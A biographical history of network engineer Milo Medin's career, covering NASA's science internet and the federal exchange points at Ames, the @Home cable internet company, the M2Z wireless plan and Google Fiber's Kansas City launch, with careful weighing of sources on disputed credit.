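# Milo Medin: a career from NASA Ames to Google and the Defense Innovation Board

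## Building NASA's science internet at Ames, 1985 to 1995

Milo Medin is an American network engineer who has worked on the internet since the mid-1980s. He ran NASA's science network from the agency's Ames Research Center in California, and then co-founded the cable internet company @Home. At Google he led the home internet service Google Fiber in its first years, along with the company's work on shared radio spectrum. He also served on the Defense Innovation Board, a committee of outside experts that advises the US Secretary of Defense, and helped write its proposed ethical principles for military AI. Since 2023 he has run the satellite company Logos Space Services.

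### From a farm to Ames

Medin's parents were immigrants, and he grew up on a farm in California's Central Valley, according to *Milo Medin*, a biography from Silicon Flatirons, a technology policy center in Colorado. Much of what follows relies on *What I saw at the Revolution* (2011), his talk about his early career to the North American Network Operators Group (NANOG). In high school he bought a modem for his Apple II computer and used it to dial long distance into a machine at Ames that gave callers access to the ARPANET, the Defense Department's research network and the forerunner of the internet.

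Medin majored in computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, where he learned the Unix operating system and later TCP/IP. He also worked part-time on defense programs at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. In both places he saw computers from different makers exchange data, which few organizations could do at the time.

TCP/IP is the set of rules computers follow in that exchange. The sending computer cuts a file into packets, small blocks of data that each carry a destination address. Routers, the machines that join one network to another, read the address and pass the packet a step closer. The receiving computer puts the packets back in order, and the sender resends any that go missing. The rules work on computers from any manufacturer. A backbone is a long-distance, high-capacity network that links smaller networks, and two networks peer when they exchange traffic directly.

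Medin joined a new networking group at Ames in 1985. Most of NASA then used computers from Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) with DEC's own operating system, while the human spaceflight centers had IBM mainframes. The Ames group copied what Medin knew from Berkeley, running Unix on its DEC machines and TCP/IP over an Ethernet cable network that covered the whole site. NASA later assigned the group to extend the internet to its other centers.

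In October 1986, at 23, Medin attended his first meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), where engineers develop the internet's technical standards. *Proceedings of the 15-17 October 1986 Joint Meeting* (Gross, 1986) lists him as the attendee from NASA Ames and notes that he gave an overview of the agency's networks on the first morning. In his 2011 talk, Medin repeated a finding from that meeting, that 5% of the communicating pairs of computers produced half of the ARPANET's traffic. The match is some evidence for his account, though he could have looked the figure up.

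The title slide for Medin's April 1989 report on the NASA Science Internet, reproduced in the IETF's *Proceedings of the Thirteenth Internet Engineering Task Force* (1989), lists him as a Sterling Software employee working in the project's office at Ames, so he was not yet a NASA official. Silicon Flatirons describes him as the office's branch chief but gives no dates.

### Two protocols on one network

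NASA scientists already had the Space Physics Analysis Network (SPAN), which used DECnet, the protocols DEC had designed for its own machines. SPAN was part of what the National Academies' *Realizing the Information Future* (1994) described as a global DECnet network for space scientists and physicists. Staff at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center in Maryland ran the agency's DECnet network. Ames was now building a second national network on expensive leased circuits, partly for the same users.

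Medin recalled "a nasty political fight" with the Goddard group. Under the compromise that ended it, the Ames network would also carry DECnet traffic, which helped justify the cost of the circuits. Proteon's routers made this practical because they could forward both TCP/IP and DECnet packets over the same line, so scientists on either side could keep their computers.

NASA's records confirm the compromise but date the full merger later than the talk might suggest. In June and July 1990, according to NASA's *NSI directed to continue SPAN's functions*, headquarters officials placed both SPAN and the TCP/IP network under the NASA Science Internet. Ames took the lead in engineering and collecting requirements, and Goddard took user services and new applications. In February 1991, according to the proceedings of a users' conference (NASA, 1991), the SPAN backbone still ran on DEC routers. Engineers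 were about to move it to the Proteon routers, which would raise its capacity from 56 kilobits per second (kbit/s) to between 392 and 728 kbit/s on the lines joining Ames, Goddard and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory.

After the move, DECnet users could no longer trace the path of their traffic across the network because the Proteon routers did not yet support this for DECnet. The users asked for an online map to make up for it.

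The managers at that conference presented the goal of a single network within three to five years based on OSI, a rival to TCP/IP from the international standards bodies. In the mailing-list thread *the original thirteen NSFNET regionals* (Paraz, 1997), engineers recalled that US policy had officially mandated OSI. One of them credited Dennis Jennings and Steve Wolff with keeping to the internet protocols at the National Science Foundation (NSF), which paid for NSFNET, the main research backbone. Medin's group made TCP/IP work inside an agency that had reasons to choose otherwise, but NSF's decision mattered most for the country.

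### Faster lines and more sites

The 1991 conference papers list sixteen new connections. The Space Telescope Science Institute in Maryland and Rice University in Texas got T1 lines, which carry 1,544 kilobits per second (kbit/s). The Cerro Tololo observatory in Chile got a 56 kbit/s satellite link, and the University of Montana got a 9.6 kbit/s connection. NASA offered network users a 24-hour operations center.

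A file of 10 megabytes, or 80 million bits, gives a sense of what these rates meant. Dividing its size by the speed of the line gives the shortest possible time, on a line with no other traffic:

| Line | Speed | Time for 10 megabytes |
|---|---|---|
| Slowest links | 9.6 kbit/s | 2 hours 19 minutes |
| First backbone circuits | 56 kbit/s | 24 minutes |
| T1 | 1.544 Mbit/s | 52 seconds |
| DS3 | about 45 Mbit/s | 2 seconds |

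NSFNET went through the same upgrades, to 1.5 and then 45 Mbit/s, according to IBM, one of its builders. Medin dated the 45 Mbit/s (DS3) version to 1992. NASA and the Department of Energy sought bids together for their own upgrade and chose the carrier Sprint, after protests from AT&T had delayed the project for more than a year.

### The Pacific links

In 1989 NASA extended the network across the Pacific. It ran a circuit to Hawaii, where its partner was Torben Nielsen of the University of Hawaii, and further circuits connected Japan, Korea, Australia and New Zealand. Within the United States, NASA meant to carry other people's traffic only to or from its own sites. The terms were looser in the Pacific, where, by Medin's account, NASA managed the network and let others in each country use it as long as NASA's own users there got their connection. The division of costs changed as use outside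 science grew.

According to *Nothing is what it seems*, on nethistory.co.nz, John Houlker of the University of Waikato went to a workshop in Princeton in late 1987 hoping to find someone to subsidize a line from New Zealand to the United States. Tony Villasenor, who headed NASA's science networking, and Jim Hart of Ames approached him there. They were tired of leasing a separate circuit for every project. They also hoped that TCP/IP links to New Zealand and Australia would persuade Japan to choose TCP/IP over OSI.

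NASA agreed to pay half of the $120,000 annual cost, which left about $10,000 for each of New Zealand's six main universities to pay. In return, Houlker had to deal with network faults at the US Antarctic program's base in Christchurch, at his university's expense.

The line went live in April 1989 at 9.6 kbit/s, but at first almost nothing happened. Medin had sent the Proteon router without a manual so that Houlker would not be tempted to open it. But the router had the wrong configuration, and Medin had to read the manual aloud over the telephone while Houlker moved a chip inside it.

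Silicon Flatirons credits Medin with leading the extension of "the first Internet connectivity" to several Pacific countries and to research stations in Greenland and the Antarctic. The claim is well supported for New Zealand. A 2002 statement in Scoop's *New Zealand Domain Change Brings End Of Era* also names NASA as one of the funders of the country's original connection. Waikato had already been exchanging messages with the internet through an American computer science network, but the new link was direct and permanent. Medin shares the credit with Villasenor and Hart, who made the deal, and Nielsen and Houlker, who ran the far ends of the link. For the other countries and the polar stations, the word "first" comes from Medin's biographies, and he does not use it for them in his own talk.

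### Where the backbones met

By 1988 the US government was paying for several backbones: NSFNET, NASA's network, the Department of Energy's ESnet, and the military's ARPANET and MILNET. Scientists on one needed to reach computers on another, but the junctions were makeshift. *Routing between the NSFNET and the DDN*, by Yu and Braun, describes the connection between NSFNET and the military networks. Horning (1989) reprinted the description for NSFNET's users in *NSFNET Proposed NSFNET/DDN Routing Improvements*. A packet for a MILNET computer left NSFNET through one of three routers that belonged to universities or regional networks, at first at Cornell, in Illinois and in Michigan. Only one router carried the traffic at any time, with the other two on standby. The packet then crossed the ARPANET to one of six machines that connected it to MILNET.

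Yu and Braun wrote that the people running these routers cooperated well. The problem was how routers learn where to send packets. Each router announces to its neighbors which networks it can reach, and they pass the information on. EGP, the protocol for announcements between separate networks, worked safely only if the networks formed a tree, with no circular paths, but the internet was a mesh.

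Scott Brim of Cornell explained the result in *IP Routing Between U.S. Government Agency Backbones and Other Networks*, a paper from about 1989 to which Medin and Hans-Werner Braun, an engineer on NSFNET, contributed. Suppose a backbone announces a route to a distant network, A, to a regional network. The regional network passes the route to a second regional network, which also connects to the backbone and announces the route back to it. If the line to A then fails, the announcement can keep circulating among the three, and packets for A may travel in a circle for a very long time. Routes could also oscillate. Medin blamed the protocols that regional networks used internally, which passed on the backbones' routing information badly. Routes repeatedly vanished and returned, and connections became unreliable.

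By Medin's account, he and Braun came up with a solution one evening in 1988 while complaining about this on the telephone. Every backbone would run a line to one building and plug its own router into a shared 10 Mbit/s Ethernet there. The routers would exchange routing announcements and traffic directly, so traffic between backbones would not have to cross a regional network. Ames offered to host the shared Ethernet because it had a secure telecommunications room, plenty of lines to the telephone company and staff on site day and night.

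The cable alone would not have stopped the loops, so the operators also agreed on rules. In principle, each client network had one primary backbone, and no other backbone would announce that network to the rest as long as the primary could reach it. NASA and ESnet accepted each other's announcements unfiltered, while NSFNET filtered everyone's. Braun (1989) had argued in *NSFNET routing architecture* for trusting peer networks more than subordinate ones.

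Medin named the site FEBA, after the military term "forward edge of the battle area", and the engineers called its Ethernet the DMZ. A second site opened at the University of Maryland in College Park. In a 1997 message to NANOG, an engineer who remembered its early days described a basement machine room with an NSFNET node, a NASA Proteon router and an ESnet router from Cisco. Senior officials eventually noticed the names and, according to nethistory.co.nz, were alarmed. The sites became the Federal Internet Exchanges, FIX-West at Ames and FIX-East in Maryland.

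Medin said the Ames exchange was operational in 1988, but records from the time suggest that at most part of it was. In April 1989 Zbigniew Opalka told the IETF meeting that the Ethernet connection between MILNET and NSFNET at Ames was still to come, and Tony Hain of ESnet reported that links to the NASA and NSF backbones were "being planned". Horning dates the direct military connection to the first half of 1989. NASA and NSFNET may have been exchanging traffic at Ames before then, but the meeting place for all the federal backbones dates from 1989.

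Sources disagree about who built the first such exchange. A University of Mississippi speaker's biography credits Medin with "the first peering point between backbone networks". The Internet Hall of Fame, in *First Internet Exchange Point Established* (2014), credits Glenn Ricart with the first internet exchange point, which connected the federal networks with the first commercial ones. Nethistory.co.nz describes the Ames and Maryland sites as the world's first exchanges. In his talk, Medin puts Ames ahead of Maryland, but he has a stake in the claim. "First peering point" must also be read narrowly, because machines already connected the ARPANET and MILNET, two national military networks. It is safer to say that Medin helped design one of the first two places where several independently run backbones met on a shared network. An engineer in the 1997 thread on the NSFNET regionals supports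 this, calling him "largely responsible for the FIX design".

### The Morris worm

On the evening of November 2, 1988, a worm written by Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, began copying itself between Unix computers through flaws in the mail program Sendmail and other services. According to Dark Reading's *The Morris Worm Turns 30*, Morris said he wanted to gauge the size of the internet. An apparent bug made the worm pile up copies on each machine until the machine slowed to a crawl. Medin called it the internet's first distributed denial-of-service attack, which overstates the intent, because such an attack is a deliberate flood of traffic from many machines. The worm crashed about 6,000 computers, a tenth of the internet. It damaged no files, according to *The internet worm*, a report in NASA's archive.

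Ames had many Unix machines and caught the worm early. Medin's team switched off the local network connections on all of NASA's backbone routers. This cut off the field centers and their users, but by his account it spared many of them from infection. The worst was over after 36 hours.

Michele Guel, then an administrator at Ames, described the same night to Dark Reading. A call woke her at 3:30 a.m., and she and her colleagues went from machine to machine, shutting them down and unplugging cables. Her account supports the early infection and the drastic response at Ames, but it does not mention the backbone routers, and Medin is the only source for the decision about them.

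He did not mention that engineers were sharing their analysis of the worm over the internet, so those who disconnected could not receive it. Eric Allman said in Computerwoche's *Morris worm turns 20* that this was why it took longer to get everyone back online.

Ames remained willing to cut connections. It hosted one of the root name servers, the computers at the top of the system that translates names into network addresses, and hackers repeatedly tried to break in. Medin said that none succeeded, and that NASA's defense of the server once led to Scandinavia being disconnected.

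### Opening the exchange to companies

The FIX was a federal facility, and federal rules limited the traffic it could carry. Medin's team used a workstation at the exchange to look for archives of pornography, whose traffic broke those rules and filled the low-capacity international lines. He feared that the network could lose its funding over a scandal.

As commercial traffic grew, NSF decided to stop running a backbone and paid for new exchange points where companies could connect their networks. Medin said the switch at the exchange point run by the telephone company Pacific Bell lost packets under even a light load, and called it "a total disaster". In 1994 Sean Doran of Sprint and Andrew Partan of the internet provider UUNET asked Ames to let commercial networks connect there.

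NASA could lawfully open the FIX to companies by the same route it used for wind tunnels and launch sites. It declared the FIX "a unique national asset" under a Space Act agreement, which let companies use the exchange if they covered its costs. Engineers built a new fiber ring for the commercial networks, which could now install their own equipment at Ames, and later connected the ring to the facilities of the carrier MFS. The resulting exchange, MAE-West, was for years one of the main exchange points on the West Coast. In *History of Tier 1 Networks*, Woodcock (2026) recalled that by 1994 a smaller exchange was already connecting its members to both MAE-West and FIX-West at Ames. Converge Digest reported in *NASA/Ames Internet exchange Joins Bay Area MetroPAIX* (2003) that the NASA exchange still served about 30 networks when it joined a larger commercial group that year.

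Medin had left Ames long before then. In 1995 the investor John Doerr recruited him to found @Home, which would provide fast home internet over cable television lines.

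## Cable internet and free wireless: @Home and M2Z, 1995 to 2010

In 1995 most people who went online from home used a telephone line, at 14.4 or 28.8 kbit/s. Bruce Ravenel, a former executive of the cable operator Tele-Communications Inc. (TCI), and John Doerr of the venture capital firm Kleiner Perkins Caufield & Byers wanted to send internet data over cable television lines instead. According to Next TV's *@Home's Time Has Finally Passed*, Doerr and fellow venture capitalist William Randolph Hearst III took the idea to Medin, who worked out the technical design. According to Medin, Doerr said he could make Medin rich, and Medin answered that he was happy at NASA because his job affected so many lives.

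TCI held 77% of the new company and Kleiner Perkins 23%, according to Institutional Investor. TCI mainly contributed its cables, which already ran into homes. Hearst, a grandson of the newspaper magnate, became the first chief executive. He had edited the *San Francisco Examiner*, according to Reference for Business, and the company planned to offer news and entertainment along with internet access. Comcast and Cox, two more large cable operators, closed a deal for shares in @Home in August 1996, and Canada's Rogers and Shaw joined the next year.

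Sources disagree about when @Home began. Next TV dates its founding to March 1995, while @Home's press release (1996) gives May. The best evidence is At Home Corporation's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-3 Registration Statement* (1999), a filing with the US securities regulator, which dates the incorporation to March 1995 and the start of operations to August.

The 1996 press release lists Medin as "vice president, network", and he was chief technology officer by 1999, although Redwood City Pulse, a local news site, says he was recruited as founder and chief technology officer. He can fairly be called a co-founder because he designed the system, but he did not run the company. Hearst ran it until July 31, 1996, when @Home appointed Tom Jermoluk of the computer maker Silicon Graphics to replace him.

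### How a web page reached the home

@Home built what it called a "parallel Internet", a private network that used the same protocols as the public one and connected to it in several places. Thomas Edwards (1996), in *@Home cable modem systems*, passed on the company's description of the design to a mailing list. Together with @Home's own outline of its architecture, it shows the route of a page from a distant website to a subscriber:

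1. The website's own computer, called the origin server, sends the page over the public internet to a point where @Home's network connects.
2. @Home's backbone carries the page to the subscriber's region. It used ATM (asynchronous transfer mode), which cuts data into small cells of equal size and switches them along a path set up in advance.
3. A regional data center, serving an area such as a city, receives the page.
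4. The page goes on to a caching server at the headend, the building from which the cable operator sends out its television channels. This server keeps a copy.
5. The cable plant takes it to the house, first over optical fiber to a neighborhood junction called a node and then over coaxial cable. The data uses a different frequency from the television channels.
6. The cable modem turns the radio signal back into packets and passes them to the computer over an Ethernet cable.

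Keeping copies close to users is called caching. @Home, whose motto was to "never move the same bits twice", gave the example of two neighbors watching the same CNN video clip. On the ordinary internet, each neighbor would download the clip from across the country, but on @Home the second would get it from the local server.

Suppose a region's subscribers request 100 Mbit/s of data and the caches supply 60% of it. The remaining 40 Mbit/s crosses the backbone and fits on one 45 Mbit/s DS3 line. Without caches, the region would need three such lines. But the cable plant must still carry the full 100 Mbit/s to the homes.

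The saving depends on how often people ask for the same thing and how long a copy stays current. Krantz (1996) warned in the *Time* article *Wired for Speed* that caches might not work for sites that changed too quickly. If the caches could supply only 30% of the data in the example, 70 Mbit/s would cross the backbone. Caching also does little for email, because neighbors rarely request the same message.

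### A shared cable

A telephone line connects one home to the exchange, but a cable system branches like a tree, so all the homes on a branch receive the same signal. In *A la Node*, Garfinkel (1996) tried a modem from LANcity, an early manufacturer, and explained how it turned two television channels into a 10 Mbit/s network. One channel carried packets from the headend to subscribers, and the other carried packets back. Each modem passed on only the packets addressed to its own computer or to everyone.

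The neighborhood therefore shared the 10 Mbit/s. If 20 homes downloaded at once and split it equally, each got 0.5 Mbit/s, still about 17 times the speed of a 28.8 kbit/s modem. @Home advertised cable modems as almost 700 times faster than a 14.4 kbit/s modem, which is the ratio when one household has the entire channel to itself. Oram wrote in *A Pyrrhic Victory Faces Either Side in the Cable Access Controversy* (1999) that cable modems were great for the first few people to sign up in each neighborhood.

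Sharing a cable network also reduced privacy. Garfinkel and a friend looked around the friend's network and found four neighbors' Macs with file sharing switched on, though none allowed guest access.

Sending data back from the home was harder. Cable systems carried television one way, and their amplifiers did not work in reverse. Radio interference from many homes also added up on its way to the headend. Operators could replace the worst stretches of cable with fiber and connect fewer homes to each node. Krantz reported that Time Warner, which ran a competing service called Road Runner, had spent nearly $175 per home on such upgrades in Akron, Ohio, for nodes of 500 homes. Modems cost another $400 per subscriber.

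@Home had planned to start in Sunnyvale, California, but extended its tests there. Its first commercial service opened in Fremont in September 1996. In its 1999 filing, the company acknowledged that performance had declined in some markets. It blamed "subscriber abuse" and was limiting how fast customers could send data.

### Medin's case for more than a fast line

Medin argued that a fast connection to the home would not by itself make the web fast. A page arrives only as fast as the slowest part of its route allows, and much of the public internet was congested. In the March 1996 press release, he compared adding users with faster modems to putting more cars on a crowded freeway, where even a sports car moves slowly.

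He made the same case to other engineers that October on the NANOG mailing list, in a reply to Kent England. England worked for Pacific Bell on its exchange point, whose switch Medin later called a disaster. Medin wrote, "This is not just a loop problem," arguing that the type of line to the home, known as the loop, hardly mattered without a network like @Home's behind it.

England (1996), in *cable modems*, agreed and said nobody was better placed than Medin to design a data network for the web. But he pointed out that networks using DSL (digital subscriber line), which sends fast data over telephone wires, needed the same caching and could add it without rocket science or proprietary technology. He then asked how much TCI and the other cable companies had committed to upgrading their lines outside the San Francisco Bay Area.

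Both men had a commercial interest, but England had identified @Home's weak point. Telephone companies could copy its caches, and it could not upgrade the cables itself because its partners owned them. In March 1999, two and a half years later, only about a quarter of the North American partners' cable plant could carry the service.

### Medin and the cable modem standard

Early cable modems from different makers did not work together. The DOCSIS (Data Over Cable Service Interface Specification) standard fixed this. It defines how internet traffic travels in both directions between headend and home, including when each modem may transmit on the shared return channel. Any compliant modem therefore works on any compliant cable system, so manufacturers can produce modems in volume and customers can buy them in shops.

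According to his University of Mississippi biography, Medin helped develop DOCSIS at @Home, and Redwood City Pulse credits him with helping to develop the cable modem itself. The second claim is hard to support if it refers to the original invention. Rouzbeh Yassini-Fard, LANcity's founder, tested a modem on a cable system in Stow, Massachusetts, in 1989, but it failed. The second-generation modem passed its first data packet in the laboratory in December 1992, as he recalls in Built In's *How We Proved the Modern Cable Internet Was Possible* (2025). LANcity had a $500 model by 1995, according to Next TV's *Broadband Is His Baby*.

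The evidence suggests that DOCSIS was a group effort led by others, not Medin. Cisco lists Comcast, Cox, TCI and Time Warner Cable as the partners behind the specification, with contributions from Rogers, MediaOne and CableLabs, the cable industry's research organization. CableLabs claims the standard as its own work. Syndeo Institute's *Development of DOCSIS* credits Robert Cruickshank with building and leading the CableLabs team that developed, tested and certified the modem. *Fast Times, Grand Visions*, by Yassini-Fard and Schley, also says CableLabs led the effort. It adds that LANcity, 3Com, Broadcom and General Instrument let the industry use their technology without royalties, and that LANcity contributed the protocol that directs traffic on the shared cable.

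Yassini-Fard and Schley do not mention Medin. In *The Souls of DOCSIS*, Cruickshank (2015) thanks seven members of the core team and many cable executives, but not Medin. These authors have their own claims to credit to protect, and Medin may well have advised on what the standard needed, since three of the four partners also owned shares in @Home. But this evidence suggests he was not one of the standard's principal authors. Some of @Home's partners delayed launching its service until DOCSIS modems were widely available, which @Home did not expect before the second quarter of 1999.

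### The fight over open access

Cable customers in @Home's territory had to use @Home for fast service, while anyone with a telephone line could dial any internet provider. @Home's contracts barred TCI, Comcast, Cox and Cablevision from buying home internet service faster than 128 kbit/s from anyone else until June 4, 2002.

Rival providers wanted regulators to open the cable networks to them. In February 1999, America Online (AOL), MindSpring, Prodigy, the telephone company US West and others formed a lobbying group, the OpenNET Coalition (Fusco, 1999, *ISPs Form Coalition In Bid For Open Access*). That April, AOL's chairman, Steve Case, told a Senate committee that he opposed regulating the internet but that the lines beneath it "must be open" (Fusco, 1999, *ISP Execs Solicit Senate for Open Access*). Portland, Oregon, and the surrounding county had already made access for competitors a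 condition of TCI's merger with AT&T.

Medin opposed an open-access mandate. When Prodigy offered to pay AT&T whatever @Home paid, he replied that competitors would need more than a share of subscriber revenue to match @Home's partnerships with 21 cable operators, according to InternetNews' *Prodigy Stumps for Access to Cable*. After AOL and the telephone company GTE publicized a trial of shared access, his company warned of slower connections, added complexity and confusion over customer support. Medin called the trial hasty and naive, and said that "smothering the cable-modem industry in an early growth stage" would hurt the country, according to InternetNews' *Excite@Home Fires Back At Open Access Cable Proponents*.

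Medin told a cable industry club in Washington that sharing the network was "quite technically feasible", according to Next TV's *Medin Calls Access Technically Feasible*. "We just didn't build the network like that", he said. That left the economic argument that operators would invest less in upgrades if competitors could use them. This was a serious point when most of the cable infrastructure still needed upgrading, but it supports a temporary exclusive right better than a permanent one.

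The companies reached their own arrangements before regulators settled the question nationally. In December 1999 AT&T agreed to let MindSpring use its cables once the exclusive contract with @Home ended in 2002. AOL announced a merger with Time Warner, which gave it its own route to cable customers. InternetNews' *AOL Adjusts Open Access Efforts* described how AOL changed its approach to open access.

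### Growth and bankruptcy

@Home went public in July 1997 and raised $94.5 million. It then gained customers quickly. The 1998 count below comes from Reference for Business, the March 1999 count from the company's filing, and the last two from the Los Angeles Times article *At Home's Internet Subscribers More Than Doubled Last Year*.

| Date | Cable modem subscribers |
|---|---|
| January 1998 | 50,000 |
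| March 1999 | 460,000 |
| End of 1999 | 1.15 million |
| End of 2000 | 2.95 million |

In January 1999 @Home agreed to buy Excite, a web search and news portal that had never made a profit. The $7.2 billion deal closed in May, and the company became known as Excite@Home. @Home was worth about $18.8 billion at its share price on May 13, just before the deal closed. Excite@Home kept buying media businesses, including the greeting card site Bluemountain.com for $780 million in cash and stock.

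Advertising revenue then collapsed, and the company filed for bankruptcy on September 28, 2001. AT&T offered $307 million for the network but withdrew after bondholders objected that the price was too low. The network closed at the start of March 2002. Bluemountain.com sold for $35 million and the Excite portal for $10 million.

Next TV called the fall in advertising revenue and media values, mostly on the portal side, "a mortal blow". The accounts for early 2001 fit this explanation. Tech Monitor reported $630.5 million in write-downs and restructuring charges tied to the media businesses in the first quarter. Revenue from home internet access rose 80% in the same quarter, to $75.4 million.

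But a write-down mostly records money or stock that a company has already spent, so it does not explain why @Home ran short of cash with nearly three million customers. The cable operators kept most of what customers paid, which left @Home with access revenue of roughly $9 a month per North American subscriber to run a national network. It had also never made a profit before the Excite deal, and by March 1999 it had accumulated losses of $245.3 million.

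The cable companies had little reason to rescue @Home. In March 2000 Comcast and Cox renegotiated their contracts so that they could leave in June 2002. AT&T, which had acquired TCI, ended up with 74% of the votes but only 23% of the shares. The media purchases made @Home's losses far larger, but the company would have faced a difficult future even without those purchases, because its largest partners could take their customers and run the service themselves.

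@Home's subscribers moved to networks run by their cable operators and kept getting the internet over the same cables. Broadband later became the American cable industry's largest source of revenue, according to Yassini-Fard and Schley. Cruickshank counts more than a billion DOCSIS modems built. Caching also spread far beyond cable. In his 2011 talk, Medin cited content delivery networks, which store data close to users for many websites, as one reason the internet could keep growing.

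### M2Z and the free wireless plan

Medin's next company was M2Z Networks, which wanted to offer portable wireless broadband nationwide and narrow the gap between people with and without internet access. The IT History Society lists Medin as founder and chief technology officer. His partner was John Muleta, a former head of the wireless bureau at the Federal Communications Commission (FCC).

The FCC divides the radio spectrum not used by the federal government into bands. It licenses companies to transmit in a particular band and area, with limits on transmission power to prevent interference. Since the 1990s it has usually auctioned the licenses for mobile services. Anyone with approved equipment can use some bands without a license, including those used for Wi-Fi.

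In May 2006 M2Z asked the FCC to grant it, without an auction, a 15-year national license to the spectrum between 2155 and 2175 MHz. In return it promised free internet service at 384 kbit/s, with a filter against indecent material, and coverage of 95% of the population within ten years. At that speed a 10-megabyte file takes about three and a half minutes to download. Advertising and subscriptions to a faster service would cover the costs, and M2Z would pay the US Treasury 5% of its subscription revenue.

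Mobile carriers objected that M2Z would get valuable spectrum without bidding for it. The FCC rejected the application in August 2007 and opened a public process to set rules for the band instead. M2Z went to court and lost in 2009.

After M2Z's application failed, the FCC's chairman, Kevin Martin, proposed in 2008 to auction the band on condition that the winner provide free, filtered internet access. T-Mobile, which held licenses for the frequencies just below, argued that devices transmitting in the new band would drown out signals to its customers' phones. FCC engineers concluded that October that the risk was not significant. Civil liberties groups opposed the filter as censorship, and the Bush administration opposed dictating a business model to the winner. Martin dropped a vote planned for December 2008. The FCC abandoned the free broadband plan in September 2010, and M2Z never launched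 its service.

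## Google Fiber, shared spectrum and Logos Space, 2010 to 2026

Medin joined Google in December 2010, three months after the FCC abandoned the free broadband plan that had grown out of M2Z's application. That week he introduced himself as vice president of access services in a post on the company's blog, *An update on Google Fiber* (Medin, 2010). His job was to oversee a project to provide a community with internet service 100 times faster than most people had.

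Medin stayed at Google for almost 11 years, according to Silicon Flatirons, which puts his departure in late 2021. Via Satellite, a trade magazine, calls him Google's former vice president of wireless services. His Ole Miss biography, written after he joined the Defense Innovation Board in 2016, still lists him in access services, working mainly on wireless networks. His work had therefore moved from fiber to radio by then, even if his title changed later.

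### A gigabit to the home

Google planned to offer internet service at one gigabit (1,000 megabits) per second. @Home had used optical fiber only as far as the neighborhood and coaxial cable from there, but Google would run fiber all the way to the house. A laser in the provider's equipment building sends data through the fiber as pulses of light. In the most common design, an unpowered splitter in the neighborhood divides the light among a few dozen homes. A box at each house turns the light into electrical signals for the home network.

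The 10-megabyte file that took 24 minutes on NASA's first backbone circuits would take 0.08 seconds on a gigabit line. Google's *Super fast fiber for Kansas City* (2012) put the average American connection at 5.8 Mbit/s, at which the same file would take about 14 seconds. It described that speed as only slightly faster than the maximum when home broadband began 16 years earlier. That comparison is doubtful, since @Home advertised a peak speed of about 10 Mbit/s in 1996.

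Medin's old argument about slow routes still applied, but the slowest part of the connection could now be the customer's own equipment. Google assured customers in 2011 that almost all new computers could handle gigabit speeds, but the Wi-Fi in most homes could not.

### Why Kansas City

In early 2010, Google had invited communities to apply. Nearly 1,100 did, and eWeek reported that 194,000 individuals also responded. Politicians jumped into freezing lakes and swam with sharks to get the company's attention. Google meanwhile tried out construction methods on its own campus and announced a test network for 850 homes at Stanford University.

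On March 30, 2011, Medin named Kansas City, Kansas, as the winner in Google's *Ultra high-speed broadband is coming to Kansas City, Kansas* (2011). He wrote that Google had looked for a place where it could build efficiently, make an impact and work well with local government and community groups. In May, Google added Kansas City, Missouri, the larger city across the river, with help from the electric utility Kansas City Power & Light, according to the company's *Everything's up to date in Kansas City* (2011). Medin still had no price to give, according to the Associated Press' *Google to expand ultra-fast broadband to KC, Mo* (2011).

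That April, Medin (2011) told a congressional committee in *Testimony of Milo Medin* that Google chose Kansas City partly because its leaders and utility had moved quickly and creatively. The utility mattered because a company can hang fiber on existing poles much more cheaply than it can dig up streets. In Kansas City, Kansas, the city owned the electric utility, so one local government controlled both the streets and the poles.

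Medin complained that many other cities charged unreasonable fees for the use of their streets and took an unpredictable amount of time to grant permits. He also said that under federal rules, companies that sold only internet access had no automatic right to attach equipment to poles at reasonable rates, a right the FCC had just clarified for several other kinds of company.

Medin's main remedy was a "dig once" policy, which requires crews that open a road for any reason to also lay conduit, an empty pipe that can hold fiber later. The pipe costs almost nothing because most of the expense is in opening and closing the street. Medin said this could cut the later cost of laying fiber by 90% or more in some cases.

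He also told the committee that Google had passed over many good proposals from California, partly because of the state's environmental review law. He thought city-owned broadband was probably the wrong choice in many places but that governments should not prohibit it.

Google wanted cheaper construction, and the hearing was about regulation holding back innovation, so Medin's testimony was also lobbying. His point about conduit is sound despite that interest. His claim about California is harder to judge, because he gave no costs for the cities that lost. He later made a related argument about net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. According to 9to5Google, he said Google strongly supported it, but that the FCC's order had not brought consumers higher speeds, lower prices or more choice of provider. He wanted laws that made it easier for new providers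 to compete.

### Signing up before construction

Google divided the two cities into 202 small areas it called "fiberhoods". Households could pre-register for $10 from July 26 to September 9, 2012 (dates from a later update to KCUR's *KCK Getting Googled*, 2011). A fiberhood qualified once enough of its households had signed up to meet a threshold, which Google set between 5% and 25%. The fiberhoods with the highest sign-up rates got fiber first.

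Google registered customers before building because the construction cost per customer depends on how many homes subscribe. Suppose it costs $50,000 to run fiber past 100 homes. The company spends $5,000 per customer if ten homes subscribe, but $1,250 if 40 do. Cable and telephone companies traditionally built first and looked for customers afterward, often because their agreements with cities required them to cover every neighborhood. Google avoided much of the risk of building where few people would subscribe. About 180 areas qualified, but registration took place online, which put neighborhoods where few people had internet access at a disadvantage.

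Qualifying households could choose among three plans:

| Plan in 2012 | Speed | Monthly price | Construction fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gigabit and television | 1 Gbit/s each way | $120 | Waived with a two-year contract |
| Gigabit | 1 Gbit/s each way | $70 | Waived with a one-year contract |
| Basic | 5 Mbit/s down, 1 Mbit/s up | Free for at least seven years | $300 |

The basic plan was about 13 times as fast as the free service M2Z had promised, but it was available only to people who could pay to have their home connected.

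### Handover, retrenchment and sale

Google Fiber connected its first Kansas City homes in late 2012 and announced more cities the next year. Silicon Flatirons says Medin led the program "during its initial years" but does not say when he handed it over. He probably did so before the summer of 2015. That July, Michael Slinger, director of Google Fiber city teams, testified for the company at a congressional hearing on broadband construction (Slinger, 2015, *Testimony of Michael Slinger*). Craig Barratt, another Google executive, ran the access business until October 2016.

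By then the expansion had stalled. Google's parent company, Alphabet, cut staff in 2016 and suspended plans in several cities. TechSpot said the service had been hard to expand profitably. In 2011, Medin had predicted some of this difficulty, since each new city required new negotiations over poles and streets.

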